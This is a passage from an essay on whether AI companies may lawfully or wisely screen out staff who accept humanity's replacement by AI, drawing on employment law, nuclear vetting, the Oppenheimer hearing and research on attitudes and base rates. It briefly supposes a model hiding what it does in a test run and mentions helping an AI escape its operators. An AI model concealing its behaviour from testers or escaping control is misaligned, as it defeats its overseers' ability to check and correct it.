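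His job could matter more than in *Higgs*. If he controlled access to a powerful model, the company might cite that as its reason for losing confidence in him. It would have to connect his belief with a real risk in his work, and its case would be stronger if it had moved him to another team instead of dismissing him. He could also claim unfair dismissal without a minimum period of service if the tribunal accepted that the dismissal related to his political opinions, but, as in California, his view might not count as political.

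His chances of winning are clearly better in London, though far from certain, and if he won he would probably get money rather than his job back. Which law applies depends mainly on where he works, so a company could lawfully penalize a belief in one office but not in another.

### De Kraker's post and Kim's warnings

The law treats the departures of two other xAI engineers very differently. Benjamin De Kraker resigned rather than delete his post ranking Grok 3, whose place he had marked "expected, tbd". According to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025), De Kraker said the company called Grok 3's existence confidential, although xAI and Musk had already discussed the model in public. Musk replied "That's weird" to the announcement of his resignation.

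If De Kraker's account is right, the company's explanation was poor, because he could not leak what it had already announced. But an at-will employer does not need a good explanation. De Kraker would do no better in London under the Equality Act, since *Grainger* excludes opinions like his about which chatbot writes the best code. His resignation would make his case harder in both places, because he would have to show that the company had in effect forced him out.

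Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon became a senior manager, has a more promising claim. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports his allegations that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, rejected his attempts to add safety measures to Grok, the company's chatbot, and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, and the allegations remain unproven.

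Kim alleges in his complaint that he warned xAI that its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. The complaint does not rest on his opinions about AI. The reference to unlawful acts matters because California's main whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Kim might have had a weaker case if he had only told his managers that superintelligence might kill everyone, even though that would be much worse than discrimination.

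California has since narrowed that gap with a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. The law bars the most advanced developers from retaliating against employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents if those employees report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If Xai dismissed Kim when he says it did, the law took effect too late to protect him.

Under the older law, Kim would have to show that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway. An engineer fired for believing that AI should replace humanity, or that it will, would not have this protection unless he had also reported a danger or a breach of the law.

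## The argument that beliefs bear on fitness to control dangerous technology

In most of the United States a private AI company may refuse to hire a successionist without giving a reason. Whether it should is a separate question, and the best case for doing so blames nobody. On this argument successionism is like poor eyesight in a pilot, which makes a person unsuited to one kind of post whatever their other merits. The steps are:

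1. Some posts give their holders power over outcomes that nobody can reverse.
2. Nobody can write rules for every decision in those posts, so much depends on the holder's judgement.
3. People's judgement follows what they value.
4. Someone who does not count human extinction as a loss lacks a reason for care that other people rely on.
5. The people at risk have not consented to it.
6. So the belief may disqualify someone from those posts.

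The conclusion covers only positions of control, whose holders can decide or change how people build, secure or release a dangerous technology. It would have little effect on Richard Sutton, since Landymore describes him as neither making the decisions at big technology firms nor designing their models.

### Posts, rules and judgement

Some people in AI have the power to do something irreversible. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. If an engineer put the file on the internet, nobody could recall all the copies.

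The company largely determines how many people have this power. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, anybody at OpenAI who could access its code could also see the technical details of many company projects. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large AI developers, recommends giving each employee only the access their work needs and requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. A company that followed this advice would have few employees who could do something irreversible alone, so it would need to worry about far fewer people's beliefs.

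Rules cannot settle every case. Suppose that a model appears to hide what it is doing in one test run out of forty. The company requires staff to report significant anomalies, so someone has to decide whether this one is significant. A second reviewer helps, but also uses judgement and sees only the results that someone thought worth passing on.

The claim that judgement follows values is only partly true, because people also act from habit, training and fear of losing their jobs. American courts have had to consider whether beliefs will determine conduct when choosing jurors for trials that could end in a death sentence. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to let Illinois execute a man after prosecutors had removed people from his jury merely for having scruples about the death penalty. Under the test in *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985), a judge may exclude a juror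 whose views would prevent or substantially impair the performance of a juror's duties. Someone who thinks executions are unjust may serve if they are willing to set that belief aside and follow the law.

A laboratory could likewise ask successionists whether they would follow its rules despite their beliefs. The comparison with jurors is imperfect because a juror decides one case in a few weeks, alongside eleven others and under a judge's instructions, and knows when to set the belief aside. An engineer makes small decisions for years, and may never notice when a belief about machines affects how long he keeps looking for a fault. So values probably matter more in his job than in a juror's.

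### What a successionist would lose

Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successor. A successionist can accept terminal extinction and still dread final extinction, so whether he has reason to be careful depends on what he thinks would replace people.

Suppose an extra month of testing would cut the chance that an AI kills and replaces everyone by one percentage point. If the human future has a value of 1, the month is worth 0.01 to someone who thinks the replacement would be worthless. A successionist might also assign a value of 1 to a worthy successor's future, and a probability *q* to the AI being worthy. The month is then worth 0.01 × (1 − *q*) to him, which gives him 90% as much reason to test as the first person if *q* is 0.1, but only 10% as much if *q* is 0.9.

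So two people with the same philosophy can differ greatly in how much reason they have to be careful. The researcher who was content with any AI that had learned from human text must put *q* close to 1. Scott Alexander, who doesn't expect good successors by default, must put it much lower.

The calculation changes if the successor's future is worth more than humanity's. If it is worth *W* times as much, the month of testing is worth 0.01 × (1 − *qW*), which is negative when *W* is greater than 1/*q*. On Michael Druggan's figure of 10^100 for a future AI's moral significance, reducing the risk of replacement does harm, so a person who acted on this calculation would have a reason to skip the test.

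Even he would have a reason for some caution. With *W* that large, raising the chance of a worthy successor by a thousandth would outweigh the value of everything humans will ever do. He should therefore want more research on machine consciousness than almost anyone else does, and would be horrified by a rushed release that filled the galaxy with unconscious machines. But most people want him to build an off switch, and he would have no reason to want one that works on a machine he considers worthy.

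These sums leave out duties. Someone can think it would be no tragedy if people chose to stop having children and the species ended, and still think that nobody may kill a single person. He would have reason to be careful because each of the billions of people alive now has a claim not to be killed. When we cross a bridge, we rely on the engineer having the same reason, and we don't ask what he thinks about the long-term future of the species. So a successionist lacks this reason only if his belief overrides his duty not to kill, as it seems to in Druggan's longer post.

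### Greed, haste and confidence

An engineer who is certain that AI cannot kill everyone has no more reason to spend an extra month on safety testing than the most extreme successionist, because he sees no risk to reduce. An executive who expects to make a fortune from an early release may skip the testing even if he agrees that the risk is real.

Haste is also easier to document than successionism. NDTV reports that OpenAI staff had warned leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working. A company that rewards employees for speed would have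 trouble screening applicants for haste.

Defenders of the fitness argument can reply that airlines test pilots' eyesight even though they have no test for recklessness. A better reply is that a hasty or overconfident engineer still thinks human extinction would be terrible and wants his friends, and perhaps his children, to live. If he saw convincing evidence that a model would kill everyone, he would probably stop, but someone who thought the model deserved to take over might not.

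This difference is real, but it matters only if the evidence arrives in time and the hasty engineer is willing to look at it. People with a lot of money at stake are often slow to accept bad news, and nobody can wait for human extinction to prove that a system was dangerous. Until the engineer accepts such evidence, a successionist who insists on testing may be the safer colleague. The argument therefore shows that some successionists have a defect that other technologists lack, but not that they are the most dangerous people working on the technology.

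### Saboteurs and biased colleagues

People who want successionists out of AI laboratories may fear two different things. One is sabotage, such as an insider who copies a model's weights or switches off a safeguard. The other is bias in everyday work, such as a reviewer who keeps concluding that worrying results are flukes.

Émile Torres's 2018 paper *Who Would Destroy the World?* describes people who would destroy humanity if they had the means. Apocalyptic terrorists expect a better world after the catastrophe, and ecoterrorists want to rid the planet of a species they consider harmful. Others follow a misguided moral theory, for example that only ending suffering matters, so that killing everything would be a mercy. Torres also includes idiosyncratic killers who hate people, such as Eric Harris, one of the murderers at Columbine High School in 1999, who wrote that no one should survive.

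A successionist who felt a duty to bring about human replacement, and was willing to use force, would belong with the people who follow a misguided moral theory. He would harm people without malice and might even grieve for them. Someone who merely wouldn't mind if humans disappeared has no obvious place in the typology, because he has no wish to destroy anything. The danger is that he may not try hard enough to stop another person, or a machine, from destroying humanity.

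The two dangers require different precautions. A saboteur has to do something the rules forbid, so access limits, logs and joint approval can stop him or at least reveal him. These measures work just as well against a thief or a spy. A biased reviewer breaks no rule and each of his decisions looks defensible, so the pattern may appear only after hundreds of them. A company can reduce this risk by giving important decisions to several people with different views, or by having someone else set the standard for releasing a model.

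The fitness argument is mainly about whether a person's beliefs would bias their judgement, but much of its emotional force comes from the fear of sabotage. A company that confuses the two could exclude too many people. A worry about biased release decisions is no reason to keep a successionist from designing a chatbot's menus. If the worry is sabotage, the company should look at what he can copy or switch off, whatever his job title.

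### Whether the public has consented

In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results, paraphrasing the questions as follows:

| Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% opposed it |
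| Humans making all major decisions | 68% wanted this |
| An AI-run future | 67% viewed it negatively |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% opposed them |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% rejected it |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| No superintelligent AI agents existing at all | 45% wanted this |

People survive in all of these futures, so the results don't directly measure opinion on human replacement. Presumably most people who reject living under a superintelligent AI would also reject dying to make room for one.

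The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors faster adoption of new technology, has criticized an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) argues that the survey was really a messaging document for the Democratic Party, since the last slide was about which rhetoric on AI "increases support for Democrats". That criticism concerns a different survey, but it is a reason to compare the new results with other pollsters'.

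Most of the polls had similar results. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten people in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC want AI kept under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The button result is less certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and most preferred to slow it down. The two findings may be compatible, because someone could freeze AI at its present level and keep using it.

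The public's lack of consent is an objection to nearly everyone who builds advanced AI, whatever they believe about humanity's replacement. Teslo quotes Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects AI to leave almost everyone permanently unemployable. Lin said people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI", but that he lives in a bubble and won't meet them. His remark was about jobs, and nothing in it suggests he would welcome human extinction.

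Lack of consent counts against successionists in particular only because people who never chose to take the risk may at least assume that the engineers want them to live, a wish successionists don't share. A trustee who privately thinks that a family's money would do more good elsewhere may still manage it honestly, but the family would want to know. This is a strong reason for someone in a position of control to disclose such a belief. It is a weaker reason to exclude him, since people who knew about the belief might be satisfied with requiring a second person to approve his decisions. A rule requiring disclosure would, however, give successionists a reason to keep quiet.

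### How the government vets people who handle nuclear weapons

The US government has spent decades deciding whom to trust with weapons that could kill millions. Its rules cover some of a person's attitudes, but they include no test of how much that person values humanity.

The Defense Department has run its Personnel Reliability Program since the early 1960s for people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Commanders review medical and personnel records and a security investigation, then continue to monitor the people they approve. A person may temporarily lose his nuclear duties because a doctor has prescribed a strong painkiller. This is a rule about eligibility, since nobody blames him for needing the medicine.

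Older versions of the department's rules also required a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" and treated flippancy about the program as a warning sign. A positive attitude did not mean a high regard for human life. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and eventually discharged him. Hering seems to have cared about mass death more than his job allowed, so a program of this kind can exclude cautious people as easily as reckless ones.

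The Department of Energy runs a similar scheme, the Human Reliability Program, for people with access to nuclear explosives and certain nuclear materials. They need a high-level clearance and take drug and alcohol tests. Every year they also undergo a medical assessment, a security review, and reviews by their supervisor and managers. The regulation lists signs that supervisors must look for, including deceit, threats to destroy property or life, money troubles, uncontrolled anger and breaches of safety procedures. It also lists hostility toward authority, which a manager could confuse with dissent. Otherwise the list covers conduct and health, and has no category for a person's philosophical beliefs.

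Security clearance reviews come closest to an inquiry into belief. Federal adjudicators follow thirteen guidelines, most of which concern matters such as debt, drugs, foreign contacts and past crimes. The first concerns allegiance to the United States and includes a warning that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs, such as advocating sabotage or terrorism, sympathizing with people who attempt them, or putting another country's interests above those of the United States. An adjudicator may excuse brief involvement in such activities if it came from curiosity or academic interest.

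Successionism fits awkwardly into that guideline because the guideline's drafters were thinking of other countries rather than AI. An engineer who urged people to help an AI escape from its operators would probably fail under it for advocating sabotage. An engineer who argued at a symposium that conscious machines might deserve to replace humanity would not have sided with a foreign power or advocated a crime, but he still couldn't be sure of passing, because adjudicators resolve doubts against the applicant.

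Someone could answer that all these schemes already assume a commitment that successionists lack. An applicant who didn't care whether the United States survived would fail, and humanity seems at least as important. The analogy has some force, but officials applying the guidelines infer a lack of allegiance mainly from what people do, advocate and join. A comparable rule for AI would apply to people who had supported breaking containment, but not to those who only thought a successor might be worth having.

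### The Oppenheimer hearing

In 1954 the US government considered J. Robert Oppenheimer's opinion of a weapon as evidence of his fitness. Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the country's nuclear program.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no upper limit on its power. Oppenheimer joined the majority in writing that "a super bomb should never be produced", because using one would mean slaughtering vast numbers of civilians. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

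In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December Kenneth Nichols, general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), sent him a letter of charges. Nearly all the charges concerned Communists he had known, including his brother and his wife, and a lie he had told in 1943 about an approach from his friend Haakon Chevalier. Chevalier had mentioned a way of passing information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer had refused, but he reported the approach only months later and invented some of the details. The AEC had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947.

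Nichols's last charge was new, and at this stage it made Oppenheimer's opinion of the hydrogen bomb part of the accusation. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb on moral and other grounds, had kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and had slowed its development.

A three-man board heard the case in private over nearly four weeks in April and May 1954. Its members had already spent days reading the FBI's file with the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, while Oppenheimer's lawyer could not see it because he had no clearance. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Robb questioned Oppenheimer at length about his moral qualms, and whether they had begun after Hiroshima or only with the hydrogen bomb.

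The most damaging witness was the physicist Edward Teller, who had wanted to build the hydrogen bomb since the war. Teller said he assumed Oppenheimer was loyal, but he had found Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated, and "would feel personally more secure if public matters would rest in other hands". He said that if the question was Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgement since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant him clearance. This is the version of the fitness argument that concerns bias, and Teller kept it separate from any fear of treachery.

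The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. All three members found that he was loyal, and the majority credited him with unusual discretion in keeping secrets. The majority objected to his attitude toward security rules, his openness to influence, and his lack of candor as a witness. They also found his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program "sufficiently disturbing as to raise a doubt" about employing him in future if he kept the same attitudes. They thought the program would have started sooner if he had supported it enthusiastically. The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, replied that Oppenheimer had not hindered the bomb's development, and that refusing to clear him would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country".

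Nichols then gave the opinion much less weight. When he recommended that the AEC deny Oppenheimer clearance, he wrote that honest technical opinions had no security significance unless they came from sinister motives, and that he had found no such motives in Oppenheimer. He used the evidence about the hydrogen bomb only to judge whether Oppenheimer had told the truth.

The five commissioners decided against Oppenheimer by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract expired. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among them, dissented. The main opinion rested on "fundamental defects" of character and on Oppenheimer's associations, chiefly with Chevalier. The commissioners who signed it said that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb, and that neither they nor the board had attached importance to it. Their claim about the board is hard to reconcile with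 its finding, though the board might have said that it was judging his conduct.

Every official who relied on the opinion was later followed by a superior who disclaimed it as a ground. But by then the charge had helped to bring the case, given Robb days of questions, and brought in Teller. An official who wants to punish an opinion can usually find another ground before he has to sign a decision.

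On 16 December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the AEC's decision. She found that the commission had run a flawed process that violated its own regulations, and said that later evidence had shown more of the process's unfairness and further confirmed Oppenheimer's loyalty. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance. The order therefore strongly supports fair procedure but leaves open whether an official may ever weigh an opinion like his.

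The case should also worry supporters of the fitness argument because Oppenheimer's supposed defect was that he cared too much about mass killing. Teller and the board inferred bad judgement from his values, as critics now do with successionists. If the people in charge want a technology built quickly, they may decide that the unfit employee is the one who minds most about human extinction. Oppenheimer, however, was an adviser whose job was to give opinions. Penalizing an adviser for honest advice discourages honest advice, whereas an engineer who controls a model's weights has no similar duty to tell the company whether AI should replace humanity.

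### Vetting staff at AI companies

AI companies have started to examine their staff more closely, mostly because they fear spies. According to figures from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring, Anthropic advertised 33 jobs connected with insider threats in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI advertised 22, up from 9 (Huxiu, *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, the companies want former intelligence officers who can spot employees stealing trade secrets and outsiders using blackmail or coercion.

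The immediate cause was an arrest at OpenAI. US prosecutors allege that an engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Both cases are about serving another state, and neither involves a belief about AI replacing humanity.

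The proposals that followed also concern theft and foreign influence. Amy Kremer of Humans First, a group that wants democratic oversight of AI, has called for more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, favor risk-based vetting so that American laboratories can keep recruiting researchers from abroad. After the arrest, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers wanted tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would catch a successionist saboteur without any inquiry into his beliefs.

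Other proposals borrow from the nuclear industry. RAND has studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries for lessons that AI laboratories could use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a hazard scale for AI models, based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models and independent examiners inside the companies. A government that copied the facilities' safeguards might well copy their reliability programs too, which check for drug use, debt and deceit.

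Clearance rules already apply to some AI staff. OpenAI's job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* calls for an understanding of the federal manual for contractors who handle classified information. An engineer who does classified work is subject to the allegiance guideline, whatever the company thinks of his philosophy.

Private checks worry me more than the formal ones, because they have no such guideline.

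Huxiu reports that security chiefs recommend looking into staff's backgrounds, social lives and finances, and giving them polygraph tests. An investigator who read an engineer's social media would quickly find posts like Druggan's, and would have to decide what they meant with no rule to follow and nobody to review the decision. The investigator might mistake a philosophical argument for a threat, or miss a real threat from someone who never posts.

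These checks would probably also miss the people who matter most. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the *Wall Street Journal* that some AI researchers regard favoring people over AI as a "mind virus" and think that humans should "get out of the way". He said that few people believe this, but that "they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". He gave no number, and Landymore's report of his comments identifies none of them. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, agrees that successionism doesn't seem common, but mentions people in San Francisco who said it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

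If Lanier is right, screening job applicants would catch the wrong people. Huxiu reports that corporate security teams have no veto over executives, and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of an executive being compromised. The nuclear programs have the same gap, which Major Hering asked about. They cover the officers who would launch the missiles but not the president who would give the order. xAI could dismiss Druggan, but no manager there could dismiss Elon Musk for calling humanity a biological bootloader. A rule that reached owners and founders would almost certainly have to come from government, and it would have to satisfy the Supreme Court's decisions in *United States v. Brown* and *United States v. Robel*.

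## How well beliefs predict conduct

The fitness argument assumes that people's judgment follows what they value. Psychologists have tested a broader version of this assumption for decades by comparing people's stated attitudes with their behavior. They usually report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if the attitude doesn't help predict the behavior and 1 if it predicts it perfectly.

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies and found that correlations between attitudes and behavior were rarely above .30, according to MeasuringU's *Do Attitudes Predict Behavior?*. He concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them. His article "created a real fracas among scholars", according to *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017), and many researchers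 gave up on the link during the 1970s.

Reviewers who had more studies were less pessimistic. *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (Kraus, 1995), a meta-analysis (statistical pooling) of 88 studies, found that attitudes predict future behavior "significantly and substantially". *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) pooled 797 studies and found an average correlation of .41 for behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure.

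Suppose that half of a group holds an attitude and half behaves in the matching way. A correlation of .41 then means that about 70% of those with the attitude behave that way, as do about 30% of the others. That would help a pollster predict what a group will do, but a manager judging one employee would be wrong about three times in ten, even though half the group behaves that way. Some published correlations probably also overstate how well a manager could predict conduct, because Kraus found stronger ones in studies that relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Someone planning sabotage would not answer such a questionnaire honestly.

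### When attitudes predict better

In Kraus's analysis, attitudes predicted behavior better when people were certain of them, held them steadily, recalled them easily, and had formed them through direct experience. They also predicted better when the question closely matched the behavior. According to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021), a review chapter, general attitudes toward policies, people or institutions correlate well with patterns of behavior but not with specific acts. To predict whether someone will take the bus tomorrow, it helps much more to know what he thinks of taking the bus tomorrow than what he thinks of environmentalism.

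Successionism is a very general attitude. Someone who thinks that conscious machines would deserve the future has an opinion about an outcome that may never arise, and we can infer little from it about whether he will skip a safety test. A laboratory would learn more by asking whether he would shut down a model he admired if his manager told him to. Successionists also differ in how certain they are. Michael Druggan defended the core of his view after losing his job over it, whereas the researcher who was "okay with it" over dinner might have put things differently later.

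People also need a chance to act on their beliefs. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* found that social pressure and difficulty weaken the link between attitudes and behavior. An engineer who can copy a model's weights alone faces less of both than one who needs a colleague's approval. So a company partly controls how much its employees' beliefs affect their conduct.

### Radical opinions and radical acts

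Most of these studies concern ordinary behavior. Research on terrorism is closer to what people fear from successionists, which is that their opinions might lead them to do something drastic and illegal. The comparison is unflattering, and most successionists have never endorsed violence, but terrorism research provides the best available data on how often extreme opinions lead to extreme acts.

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko sort people into two pyramids. The opinion pyramid has neutral people at the bottom, then those who sympathize with a cause, those who justify violence for it, and at the top those who feel a personal moral duty to commit it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a person can be at the top of one and the bottom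 of the other.

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, state that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. They based this figure on polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing in defense of Islam was sometimes or often justified. They projected this to about 50,000 adults in each country and compared it with the number of people who had taken jihadist action, perhaps a few hundred.

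In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) also compared how many people hold the most radical opinions with how many act on them. About 3% of American Muslims in their polls agreed that jihad was a personal moral duty. They estimated that this represented 75,000 people, although 3% of the 2.15 million adults they cite is 64,500. Fewer than 100 American Muslims had been linked to terrorism between 2016 and 2018. They make the same point about QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a satanic cabal controls the world's governments. In one poll, 17% of American adults endorsed a central QAnon belief, yet by February 2021 researchers had identified only 56 followers who had committed a crime for the cause.

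This is a crude measure of how often opinions lead to action. One of the polls had 211 respondents, each representing some 10,000 adults, so 3% of them is about six people. The researchers did not follow anyone over time and counted only people whom investigators had noticed. But these errors are too small to explain the gap between the number of believers and the number of terrorists. Even if the polls had overstated the number of believers threefold and investigators had missed two of every three terrorists, fewer than 2% of the believers would have acted.

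Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a review of 127 studies, also put the figure below 1%, but they cite McCauley and Moskalenko for it, so it is not independent confirmation. Wolfowicz and colleagues add that radical attitudes are strongly correlated with radical intentions and behavior. Both findings can be true. If one believer in 1,000 commits an attack and one non-believer in 100,000 does, nearly all believers are harmless, yet a believer is a hundred times as likely to attack as a non-believer. A company deciding whether to exclude believers needs to know how the two groups compare. McCauley and Moskalenko's totals do not show this, because they do not include how many of the terrorists held the opinion in the first place, and both psychologists stress that many people join violent groups out of love for a member, or for status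 or escape.

Anyone trying to identify dangerous successionists should probably ask what they think of using force. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries, all supporters of a governing party or followers of a major religion. They compared the 12 factors that earlier research had linked most strongly to a willingness to use violence. Three were consistently linked to it independently of the others: readiness to excuse violence, a rigid passion for the cause, and a sense of suffering discrimination. The surveys measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did.

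The discrimination finding complicates the case for barring people from jobs because of their opinions. Moskalenko and McCauley warn that suppressing radical opinions can create grievances and radicalize people who would otherwise have stayed neutral. The new survey can't show that discrimination causes violence, since people inclined to violence may be quicker to feel wronged, but a laboratory that dismissed its successionists would give them a grievance.

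The 99% figure may not apply to people in positions of control. Most of the people who told pollsters that violence was justified had no weapons, contacts or plan. McCauley and Moskalenko give the example of Humam al-Balawi, who praised jihad online for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. They suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people act. An engineer with access to a model's weights routinely has the means to act.

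### Advice on people who handle pathogens

The US government has considered how to screen insiders of this kind. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the mail infected 22 people, five of whom died. Investigators focused on a scientist at a federal laboratory, who died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel, how to ensure the reliability of people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. One option was a mandatory national program like those for people who handle nuclear weapons.

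The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a national personnel reliability program in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). The board reviewed psychological tests, polygraphs, credit checks, medical examinations and security clearances, and found little evidence that any of them could identify a dangerous insider. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but the board thought that identifying malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". A credit check would show that a graduate student had less money than a professor, but nobody could objectively turn that into a measure of reliability.

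The panel also thought the program might do more harm than an insider would. Judging by history, the threat seemed small, and the FBI already checked everyone with access against criminal and terrorism databases. Intrusive tests might drive talented young scientists into other fields, or the research might move abroad, leaving the country with fewer vaccines. Special rules that cut scientists off from their colleagues might even make them more dangerous.

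The panel did want stronger background checks, for example ones that covered suspected domestic terrorism. It advised employers to ask previous supervisors about an applicant's work history, because past performance is somewhat predictive of future conduct. Many of the people it consulted thought the best protection was a laboratory whose leaders knew their staff and whose staff felt able to report worrying behavior. The evidence for this was mostly expert opinion, so the panel demanded stronger evidence for the tests than for the alternative it preferred.

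An AI company could argue that successful screening is more valuable there than at a pathogen laboratory, because stopping insiders prevents a larger share of the danger. Most dangerous pathogens occur in nature, so a terrorist doesn't need to steal them from a laboratory, whereas the weights of an unreleased model exist only where its developer keeps them. But this difference doesn't make the tests any better at identifying the insiders who would steal.

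Screening also misses people. According to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. The committee therefore also considered how to monitor staff after hiring them.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate test works badly when it is used to find something rare. The base rate of an act or trait is how common it is in a group before anyone is tested. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the effect of a low base rate with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. The example assumes that the test is more accurate than research on polygraphs gives reason to expect.

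If the examiners set the test to catch most spies, 1,606 people fail, of whom eight are spies and 1,598 are loyal. If they set it to spare loyal employees, only 41 people fail, two of them spies. The other eight spies pass, even though the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly.

The committee concluded that agencies should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees, and that if they did use them, a failed test should lead to an investigation and not directly to a penalty. Doctors often follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. The committee accepted that fear of the test might deter some spies or prompt confessions. The Department of Energy later cut its testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

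The polygraph is meant to detect spying, but even a perfect test for successionism would detect only an opinion. The company would still have to guess which of the people who held that opinion might act on it.

### An invented laboratory

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. An AI laboratory has 2,000 staff, of whom 200 are successionists. Over some period, each successionist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing a catastrophic act, such as releasing a dangerous model, and everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

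The expected number of acts by successionists is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2. For the other 1,800 people it is 1,800 × 0.0001, or 0.18. Successionists are a tenth of the staff but account for more than half of the total of 0.38. If the laboratory excluded all of them, the total would fall to 0.18, but 999 of every 1,000 people excluded would never have committed such an act.

The result is worse if people hide their opinions, as they would have reason to do if they could lose their jobs over them. If half of the successionists kept quiet, the laboratory would exclude 100 people and the total would fall only to 0.28. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that those who hide their opinions are no more dangerous than those who don't, and someone who intended to release a model would have the most reason to hide. In the extreme case, where everyone who would act keeps quiet, the exclusions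 would not reduce the successionists' 0.2 at all.

| What the laboratory does | People excluded | Expected catastrophic acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.38 |
| Excludes every successionist | 200 | 0.18 |
| Excludes the half who admit it | 100 | 0.28 |
| Adds controls that stop nine acts in ten | 0 | 0.038 |
| Adds the controls and excludes every successionist | 200 | 0.018 |

The controls in the last two rows might include a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights. The figure of nine in ten is invented too, but whatever the true figure is, controls have the advantage of also covering the other 1,800 people and the successionists who said nothing.

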